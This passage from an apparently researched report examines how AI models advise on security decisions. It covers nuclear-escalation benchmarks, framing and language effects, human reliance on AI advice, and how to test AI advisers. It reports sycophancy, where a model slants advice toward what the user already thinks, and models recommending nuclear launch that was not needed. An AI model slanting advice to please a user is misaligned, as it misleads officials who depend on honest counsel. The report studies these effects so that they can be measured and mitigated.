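A fixed list of options can also leave out the answer a model would otherwise give. The researchers reran 17 prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. GLM and Gemini had declined to cooperate in about 70 per cent of their arms-control answers in the main test, but this may reflect the missing option more than their attitude to treaties. Some of the instability could have the same cause, because a model without a good option may alternate between two poor ones. The original lists were still informative, since for 28 of the 40 proposals at least one of two expert reviewers judged that the closest listed option was the one the model had usually chosen.

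### Different advice for different states

The nuclear-option rate also depended heavily on which state the model was advising:

| State advised | Average of all eight models | GLM | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 55% | 14% |
| Pakistan | 20% | 35% | 16% |
| Russia | 17% | 28% | 11% |
| France | 17% | 27% | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| China | 12% | 20% | 9% |
| India | 11% | 16% | 9% |
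| Israel | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| United States | 10% | 13% | 8% |

Unlike shuffling the options, changing which country is being advised can be a good reason to change the advice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so a nuclear threat might fit its strategy but be reckless for the United States. China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, and a human adviser who ignored that pledge would be doing a poor job. In the "None of the above" test, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned it.

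Another, less flattering explanation is that a model asked to advise North Korea may instead be predicting what the country would do, based on what people have written about it. Researchers could test this by describing an unnamed state with North Korea's arsenal, conventional forces and doctrine. The facts would explain the rate if it stayed near 31 per cent, and the country's name would explain it if the rate fell to the American level. The benchmark did not include this test, so Jensen and colleagues are right not to call the differences bias. The answer also matters to planners in Washington, who might ask a model to play North Korea in an exercise.

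Much the same team had found a different ranking a year earlier. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios, varying which countries filled each role. In scenarios with two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Elbaum and Panter cite this study for the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small Llama 3.1 model. CSIS, the think tank behind the study, published a dashboard, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which shows that Claude chose force about 17 per cent of the time and the Llama model about 45 per cent.

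CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the country differences to the models' training data, but the study did not test this. I don't think the two rankings necessarily conflict. A state with strong conventional forces can use them and has less need for nuclear threats, so the United States could sensibly rank near the top of one and at the bottom of the other. But anyone who had seen only the earlier study might have expected models to be most aggressive when advising Washington, which would have been wrong on nuclear questions.

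The earlier benchmark also shows how much a model's advice depends on the options it is given. In one scenario, a government that has declared a border treaty void can only accept the existing border or send troops to occupy the disputed area. When other scenarios offered a middle option, such as a threat of force, Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly took it and no longer stood out as escalatory. An official who offers a system only extreme options should therefore expect extreme advice. Switching to the middle option is reasonable because it is better than the other two, but it would be a fault if adding that option reversed a model's preference between the original two.

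### The same facts in other words

In the nuclear benchmark, some prompts included an extra sentence saying the situation threatened the state's survival, and another saying that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response or that some officials favoured one. Together, these sentences raised DeepSeek's nuclear-option rate from 16 to 24 per cent, and the rates of GPT-5.2 and GLM by about 4 percentage points each. The other five models' rates did not change reliably.

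Whether that is a fault depends on which sentence caused it. An analyst's assessment that the state may not survive is new evidence, and advice should respond to it. Some colleagues' support for a nuclear strike is not evidence about the enemy, and advice that moves towards their view may just be sycophantic. The benchmark always added the two sentences together, so it cannot separate their effects.

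*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test, though from outside security policy. It uses 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and describes the odds in each either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure, such as "a 60 per cent chance of success" or "a 40 per cent chance of not succeeding". Seven models changed their recommendation between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32 per cent of cases. Only 0.6 per cent were complete reversals between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, a model was uncertain when it read about success and advised against the action when it read about failure.

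This is a *framing effect* in the strict sense, and it is a fault. If it carries over to military advice, a planner who reports expected losses will get more cautious recommendations than one who reports expected survivors, from the same figures. In a smaller test with three models, simply stating both probabilities in the prompt reduced the rate of changed recommendations from 34 to 7 per cent. Instructing the models to look past the wording reduced it only to 23 per cent.

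Rewording a question does not always change a model's answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, and found no reliable shift in four models' choices.

Officials usually get written advice from an AI system rather than a multiple-choice answer, and written advice is harder to compare. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for free-text advice on a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, adapted from the game Lamparth had used with human experts. The researchers scored the difference between pairs of answers from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08,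 rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37. They treated scores above 0.25 as differences in substance, and all five models typically gave answers that differed by more than this when they received the same prompt repeatedly.

GPT-4 gave two different answers in a pair that scored 0.73. In one, it advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. In the other, it advised spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing crews to use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. It recommended going to the United Nations in both, and a president could follow most of the advice in both answers. A high score therefore does not prove that two answers contradict each other, but a president who saw only one would not have known what the other proposed.

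The models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident, probably because fewer responses made sense. Shrivastava and colleagues also gave four OpenAI models 20 versions of the briefing that all meant the same thing. They set the temperature to zero, so that the models always picked the most likely next word, but the answers still differed in substance. At that setting, an official who repeats a question word for word will usually get the same answer, but a colleague who phrases it differently may not. These models are old, and current ones may score differently.

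### English and Japanese

The language of a prompt can affect the advice much more than its wording. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent ran the one-sided nuclear game in four languages, with 30 runs for each model and version. In one version, the model's side is already certain to win, so a launch is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs of this version but in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of the English runs, 13 per cent of the Japanese ones, and all of the French and Portuguese ones.

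Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude had to reason:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning mattered most. The fall from 93 to 37 per cent was between two versions with the same English prompt, so translation cannot explain it. Claude had translated the prompts into Japanese, and a slanted translation could explain part of the difference between the rows. When it reasoned in Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral duty or millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt.

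The table also shows that Claude launched in 40 per cent of runs when given an English prompt and no instruction about reasoning. Telling it to reason in English, which it was presumably already doing, raised that to 93 per cent. The instruction has nothing to do with the conflict, so the change is a fault whichever decision is right.

Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs, but in the nuclear benchmark it chose nuclear use in less than 0.01 per cent of its answers. The difference may reflect sound judgement, because Touchent's prompt describes a board game, tells the adviser to win and rules out retaliation, while the benchmark asks what real states should do. Still, a tester who had seen only one result would have badly misjudged how the model behaves in the other setting.

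The evidence on other political questions is mixed. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answers about Russia and Ukraine lean more towards Russia in the languages of countries where the public views Russia more favourably. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found that switching between English, French, Russian and Chinese rarely changed a model's position on disputes between countries. Translation changes the wording as well as the language, so a study should check the effect of each. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) did this with political questionnaires and found that the differences between languages persisted after rewording, although the results for individual models sometimes shifted considerably. An alliance whose members consult the same system in different languages would have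 to test it in each language.

### What asking again can and cannot repair

Asking the same question repeatedly shows how divided a system is. In the boarding example, ten or twenty runs would show the official that the system has no firm recommendation, which is more useful to know than any single answer. But the 60 per cent is only the share of runs that favoured boarding, not the probability that boarding is right.

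Taking the majority answer helps less when a system is this divided. The majority of nine runs would favour boarding only 73 per cent of the time, and the majority of 25 runs 85 per cent. Rare answers take even more runs to find. If a system recommends something disastrous once in 100 runs, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Repeating a question also doesn't reveal faults that depend on its wording. In the smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, answers to the same prompt disagreed only 7 per cent of the time, but answers disagreed 34 per cent of the time when one version gave the probability of success and the other the probability of failure. Testers should therefore also vary the wording and the order of the options, and state both probabilities.

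Repetition also cannot correct an error that a system makes most of the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one on 40 per cent of runs. The majority of 25 answers will then be right only 15 per cent of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls this "backfire" and measures it on hard science questions. Agreement is even less informative when models reason at length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched the reasoning mode of otherwise unchanged models on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on.

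Asking several models is of limited help, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. These shared mistakes could be detected only because the questions had an answer key. A decision such as whether to board a ship has none, so if 15 models agree on it, they could be right or could share a mistake, and further votes would not show which.

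## Do people rely on AI advice too much or too little?

AI advice helps or harms only if officials act on it. In experiments, people show *automation bias*, following a machine more than its record warrants, but they also often show *algorithm aversion*, keeping to their own judgement when the machine's is better. Much of the debate about military AI assumes that automation bias is the main danger. Which error does more damage depends on how good the adviser is and whether people can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

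### Friend or enemy aircraft?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a security decision, predates current AI systems. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as its tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten pictures in which some features were partly or fully hidden. A "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right.

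Participants with the least background in AI changed their answer in about 20 per cent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI until they learn more and see its limits.

These rates cover all rounds, but an adviser that is right half the time contradicts the participant's first answer in only half of them, however good the participant is. If people changed their answers only when the AI contradicted them, they gave way in about 40, 50 and 32 per cent of those rounds. Giving way is not always a mistake. Participants who had done badly during practice made better use of corrections if they knew more about AI, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance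 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that appropriate reliance requires avoiding both over-reliance and under-reliance, so a tester has to count the two errors separately.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people with some university education. The cadets did a picture task with AI advice in May 2025, and the others had done the same task in an earlier survey. On the easier pictures, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

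The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still being tested, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both. A commander would want officers to take testing into account as the cadets did. But military training may not explain the difference between the cadets and the public, because the two surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT was released between them.

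The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say their analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, which should be about half of the rounds with AI advice. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them. That makes about 520 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and a cadet who keeps a right answer has not rejected advice. The study is decent evidence that cadets resist bad advice, but weak evidence of how often they reject good advice.

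### Advice that fits what the official already thinks

Officials may also follow advice selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 Dutch police officers considered scenarios involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where to go to help seal off the area. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition much more than those that contradicted it. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust.

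An official who follows AI advice only when it matches their own judgment makes the same decisions they would make without the system, however accurate it is. The system changes only the official's confidence and perhaps the file, which now records that the AI agreed. Selten and colleagues see an advantage in this because officers can correct a faulty recommendation, but it also means that accurate advice won't change a biased officer's decision.

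Keeping one's own answer can still be rational. Suppose an officer is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and a system is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the officer is right 69 per cent of the time and should overrule the system. If the accuracies are reversed, the officer is right in only 31 per cent of disagreements and should defer to the system. Selective adherence is a fault when officials don't know which of these situations they are in.

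An AI system can make the problem worse by slanting its advice towards the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants consulted a language model on tasks that included stock-market forecasts and support for public policies. The model framed its advice in favour of what each participant was already inclined to do. An official who states a view before asking may therefore get advice that supports it, and follow the advice for that reason.

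### Good advice that people reject

Relying too little on a machine's advice can be as deadly as relying on it too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

Soldiers today are also wary of AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage.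 More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

This experiment shows that participants preferred human sources, but not that this preference led to worse decisions. Someone who hesitates to approve a strike that would kill many civilians may be right to do so. Participants in a study also don't have hundreds of targets waiting, as operators in a war might. The study, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), mentions reports that many operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, so the evidence from actual war is disputed.

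Professional experience can increase under-reliance. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) measured the *weight of advice*, or how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Someone who guesses that a port holds 40 ships, hears 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Security officials are more like the professionals, and Friedman found them very overconfident in their own judgement.

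The clearest measurement of both too much and too little reliance comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers to questions about cases, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, they adopted the model's answer 64.3 per cent of the time. When their first answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their own 64.6 per cent of the time. So they rejected good advice and accepted bad advice at almost the same rate, a little over a third of the time.

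But the model was right much more often than it was wrong, so the physicians had many more chances to miss good advice than to follow bad advice. The published figures imply that they corrected about 110 answers with the model's help and changed about 23 correct answers to wrong ones. They also kept about 60 wrong answers when the model had the right one. Under-reliance thus led to more than twice as many errors as over-reliance, even though the physicians were equally prone to both. As AI systems improve, officials will have more chances to miss good advice. Over-reliance may still do more harm overall if the few errors that people accept are the most serious.

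### What users think the system knows

Users could avoid both errors if they knew which answers to trust. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, tested how well people can tell. The study compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with the probability that people assigned to it after reading the model's explanation. The model's internal confidence matched its actual accuracy much more closely than people's confidence in the model did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly thought the model was more accurate than it was.

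Longer explanations increased people's confidence in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. The models' standard explanations also did not reflect the models' uncertainty. These models are now several generations old, and current ones are right more often, but readers can still mistake length for knowledge.

Volume also makes AI systems persuasive on policy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared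 with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. In a follow-up, the researchers made an AI system write at about the same length and speed as a person. It then no longer had an advantage over debaters who had practised against it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the study, 76,977 people talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.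 A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the change in opinion remained.

The models in both studies were told to persuade, which an official's adviser normally is not. Officials also know more about their subject than most of the public, and in the 2026 study the AI systems' advantage was somewhat smaller among well-informed people, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Still, an official who notices that a long, detailed answer has changed their mind should not take this as evidence that it is right. They need to check the claims that persuaded them, and a system can produce claims much faster than anyone can check them.

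### When a human reviewer lowers accuracy

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the gap was 0.23 standard deviations, a unit that makes different tasks comparable, though people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination gained 0.46 when the human was the stronger partner and lost 0.54 when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses came in decision-making, while tasks such as writing showed gains.

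Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, which would put the average assisted person ahead of about 70 per cent of unaided people. But people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

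More capable systems have therefore not solved the problem. The second result is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI alone and results varied greatly between studies. AI agents also selected and read the papers, with only small human checks.

Like the jumpy official who overruled a better system too often, a reviewer can make a good system worse, and a little algebra shows when this happens. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but spoils a share *s* of its right answers. The final accuracy is

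*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

so the review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*. Take a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the right answers. With a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy to 86 per cent. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same reviewer lowers it to about 93 per cent, because there are now so few errors to correct and so many right answers to spoil. To be useful with the better system, this reviewer would have to spoil fewer than 2.6 per cent of its right answers.

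The reviewer may also correct a smaller share of the errors as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI system suggested a wrong reading of a mammogram. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In another experiment, recruiters with a better AI system read applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately flawed one.

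A reviewer who lowers accuracy by two points may still be worth having if they catch the most serious errors. But a reviewer who reads only the system's output is much less likely to catch them than one who checks the underlying evidence, as officials did in the ship case.

### Tested remedies

*Showing confidence* has some of the best experimental support, provided that the confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested advice from AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It measured this by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is worthless and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Each increase of 0.1 raised the accuracy of person and AI together by about 2 percentage points relative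 to the better of the two alone. Steyvers and colleagues narrowed the gap between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's accuracy by rewording its explanations to express its own degree of doubt.

Explanations of AI advice have had mixed effects. They reduced aversion among the Israeli personnel but did not increase the Dutch police officers' trust. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI in experiments that included explanations, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI recommendation. Adding analysis written by a language model changed little, but people made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately when an algorithm chose which pieces of analysis to show them in each case. So the choice of explanation seems to matter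 more than whether there is one. An explanation that only raises trust will lead people to follow more bad advice as well as more good advice.

In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, measured against both people alone and whichever of the two did better alone. A ministry could have an AI system search the documents while an analyst judges the sources, instead of having the analyst approve or reject a finished answer. The finding is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it.

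*Recording one's own judgement before seeing the AI's advice* is commonly recommended, for good reason. It stops the system from shaping the official's first impression, and it lets an institution count how often the advice corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one. Keeping that judgement out of the prompt also gives the system less opportunity to tailor its advice to the official's view. But people may become attached to an answer once they have written it down, which would increase under-reliance. The aircraft and physician experiments cannot show whether this happens, because all participants answered before seeing the advice, leaving no comparison group that saw it straight away.

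*Training with feedback* is promising but has little direct evidence. Friedman's two minutes of training improved officials' own probability judgements, not their use of an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn gave all their participants feedback in the practice rounds, so they could not measure its effect on reliance. Participants who got every practice picture right later changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. This difference is sensible if people have learned how good they are at the task, but they also need to learn how good the adviser is, and the practice rounds gave them no feedback on that. A better test would randomly give some officials a few dozen past cases with the system's advice and the true answers, then count both kinds of error on new cases.

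## How can competence be tested when answers can be scored?

Training with feedback requires past cases with known answers, and an institution needs the same material to find out how good its AI adviser is. Published benchmarks can help it choose between models, but none of the scored tests described so far covers sanctions policy or naval logistics. An office that wants advice on sanctions therefore has to build its own test. This mostly takes care and expert time, but the score can overstate the system's competence for many reasons.

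### Building a test for sanctions advice

Competence should be tested on specific tasks, because "Is the system good at sanctions policy?" is too vague to score. A test could give the system a proposed shipment, the companies involved and the rules in force on a certain date, then check whether it correctly says if the shipment needs a licence and cites the right rule. Forecasts, such as whether a government will give way within six months of new sanctions, need a separate score. Many published tests are less rigorous. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About a fifth of the benchmarks did not define the ability they were meant to measure, and fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks.

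The questions should resemble the office's actual work. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw past cases at random from its files, then add cases from rare but important categories and score those separately. Ready-made tests can give misleading scores. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam for students without calculators. Its examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle awkward numbers. Exercises for new sanctions officers may have a similar flaw if they all have tidy facts and one clear answer.

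Practitioners should write the questions and the answer key, and a colleague should then answer each question without seeing the key. If the colleague's answer differs from the key, the key may be wrong or the question ambiguous. But an office that drops every disputed question makes the test easier than the job, so it should record how many it dropped and what they were about.

The questions also have to stay private, because a model may have memorised the answers to a published test. For this reason, the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which the US standards institute NIST launched in July 2026, runs models on unseen data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it will not help a sanctions office yet.

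A score of 85 per cent means little until the office knows how its own staff would do. Several officers should answer the same questions, with the same documents and a realistic time limit. Only 32 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a human baseline, and published baselines often leave out the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that involve images and found that 49 gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part and how their conditions differed from the AI's. The number of people matters because small baselines are imprecise. If officers give 200 answers and 75 per cent are right, the margin of error from chance alone is about 6 percentage points either way, and differences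 between officers add to it.

The office should test the system its staff will use, including the instructions, databases and search tools, because the bare model may perform very differently. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 216 past prediction-market questions, with and without an archive of Reddit posts written before the outcome. The archive improved the Brier score (lower is better) for eight of the nine. Qwen3-32B's score went from 0.234, barely better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. The ninth model got worse, and the archive also hurt forecasts where it held only speculation. The office should eventually test its staff and the system together, since people with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. *ChatBench* (2025) does this by comparing people's answers on their own with their answers in conversation with a model.

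The system should give a probability with each answer, so that the office can score its confidence as well as its correctness. Checking calibration takes a lot of data. If a system is right on 16 of the 20 answers it calls 90 per cent certain, it may just have been unlucky, because even a perfectly calibrated system would do at least that badly about 13 per cent of the time. If it is right on only 81 of 100 such answers, luck is a poor explanation, because a calibrated system would do at least that badly less than 1 per cent of the time.

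The marking scheme should also give the system a reason to admit when it does not know, because counting only right answers rewards guessing. Suppose the instructions explain that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and "I don't know" scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80 per cent.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

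The office can mark factual answers the same day, but it may have to wait months to score a forecast. Testers therefore often use *backtesting*, in which a system forecasts past events as if it did not know the outcome. The history of sanctions could supply hundreds of questions, but knowledge of what happened later easily influences the forecasts.

The outcome may be in a model's training data. Asking only about events after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends, may not prevent this. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), published cutoff dates are approximate, and a model may have information about events up to a few months later. Telling a model to ignore later information does not work, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably identify whether information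 dates from before or after a given day.

Search tools also return later information, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for pages on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, limiting results to before the day each question opened and retrieving about 100 pages per question. At least one page contained important later information for 71 per cent of the questions on Google and 81 per cent on DuckDuckGo, and at least one page revealed the answer for 41 and 55 per cent respectively.

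One question from November 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023, after the question opened. A page can also reveal an answer by omitting an event. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without mentioning a war, it shows that there was no war by 2024.

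El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved a model's score. On 93 questions from 2025, the model had a Brier score of 0.24 with leak-free pages, about the same as answering "fifty-fifty" every time, and 0.11 with the most revealing pages, which made it look like a good forecaster. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers had picked questions for which the search had turned up the answer.

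The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a tester in 2026 asks whether a country will leave a sanctions regime before 2035. If the tester already knows the answer, it has to be yes, because "no" cannot be confirmed until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

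Even a little knowledge of later events is enough to distort a score. Suppose a system with no such knowledge would have given an event a 40 per cent chance, and the event happened. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the score falls to 0.09. Moving halfway therefore produces three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this holds for any leak that moves a forecast straight towards the outcome.

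Testers usually check for leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, assuming that a leak would raise its scores on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, so that none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions than on the later half, probably because models legitimately know more about the world close to their cutoff than about the world a year later. For the same reason, similar scores before and after a cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leaks.

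Zhang and Stadie recommend adding an outside reference, such as a second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. If time would affect both models' performance equally without leaked outcomes, any extra drop in the first model's performance after its cutoff measures the leak. Another remedy is to replace live web search with a frozen archive, as Ye and colleagues did.

*Live forecasting* avoids all these leaks, because nobody knows the answers yet. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard, but it is slow. An office might therefore use backtests on a frozen archive to eliminate weak systems, then give the remaining ones live questions with short deadlines. That would still leave some doubt about their long-term forecasts, such as whether sanctions will change a government's policy within five years.

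### What would a simple rule score?

Ye and colleagues drew their questions from 3,427 resolved yes-or-no markets, 83 per cent of which ended in "no". Without knowing anything about the events, someone could have been right 83 per cent of the time by always answering "no", or had a Brier score of about 0.14 by always giving "yes" a 17 per cent chance.

Many policy questions have a similar bias towards nothing changing, for example if a government nearly always renews its sanctions. The office can measure what a system adds with a *skill score*:

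1 − (system's Brier score ÷ simple rule's Brier score)

A system that scores 0.12 when the rule scores 0.14 has a skill of about 14 per cent, and a system that only matches the rule has a skill of zero.

Ye and colleagues balanced their test set, with 106 questions that ended in "yes" and 110 that ended in "no", so that always answering "no" would be right only 51 per cent of the time. This is a good way to expose a forecaster that relies on such a rule, but it also penalises one that has correctly learned that most proposed changes never happen. Scores on a balanced set therefore do not show how well a system would do on the office's usual mix of questions. Ye and colleagues also compared each forecast with the market price at the time, which is much harder to beat than a fixed rule.

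Testers should compare an AI system with a simple method on factual questions too. If a keyword search of the sanctions list gets 84 per cent of the licence cases right, an AI system that gets 85 per cent right may not be worth the trouble.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose the office wants to tell a system that is right 80 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent of the time. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where there is none (the *significance level*) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the *power*). If each system answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per system is

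*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. With 0.80 and 0.85 this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or about 900 questions per system. Because the formula squares the gap between the systems, a gap half as wide takes about four times as many questions.

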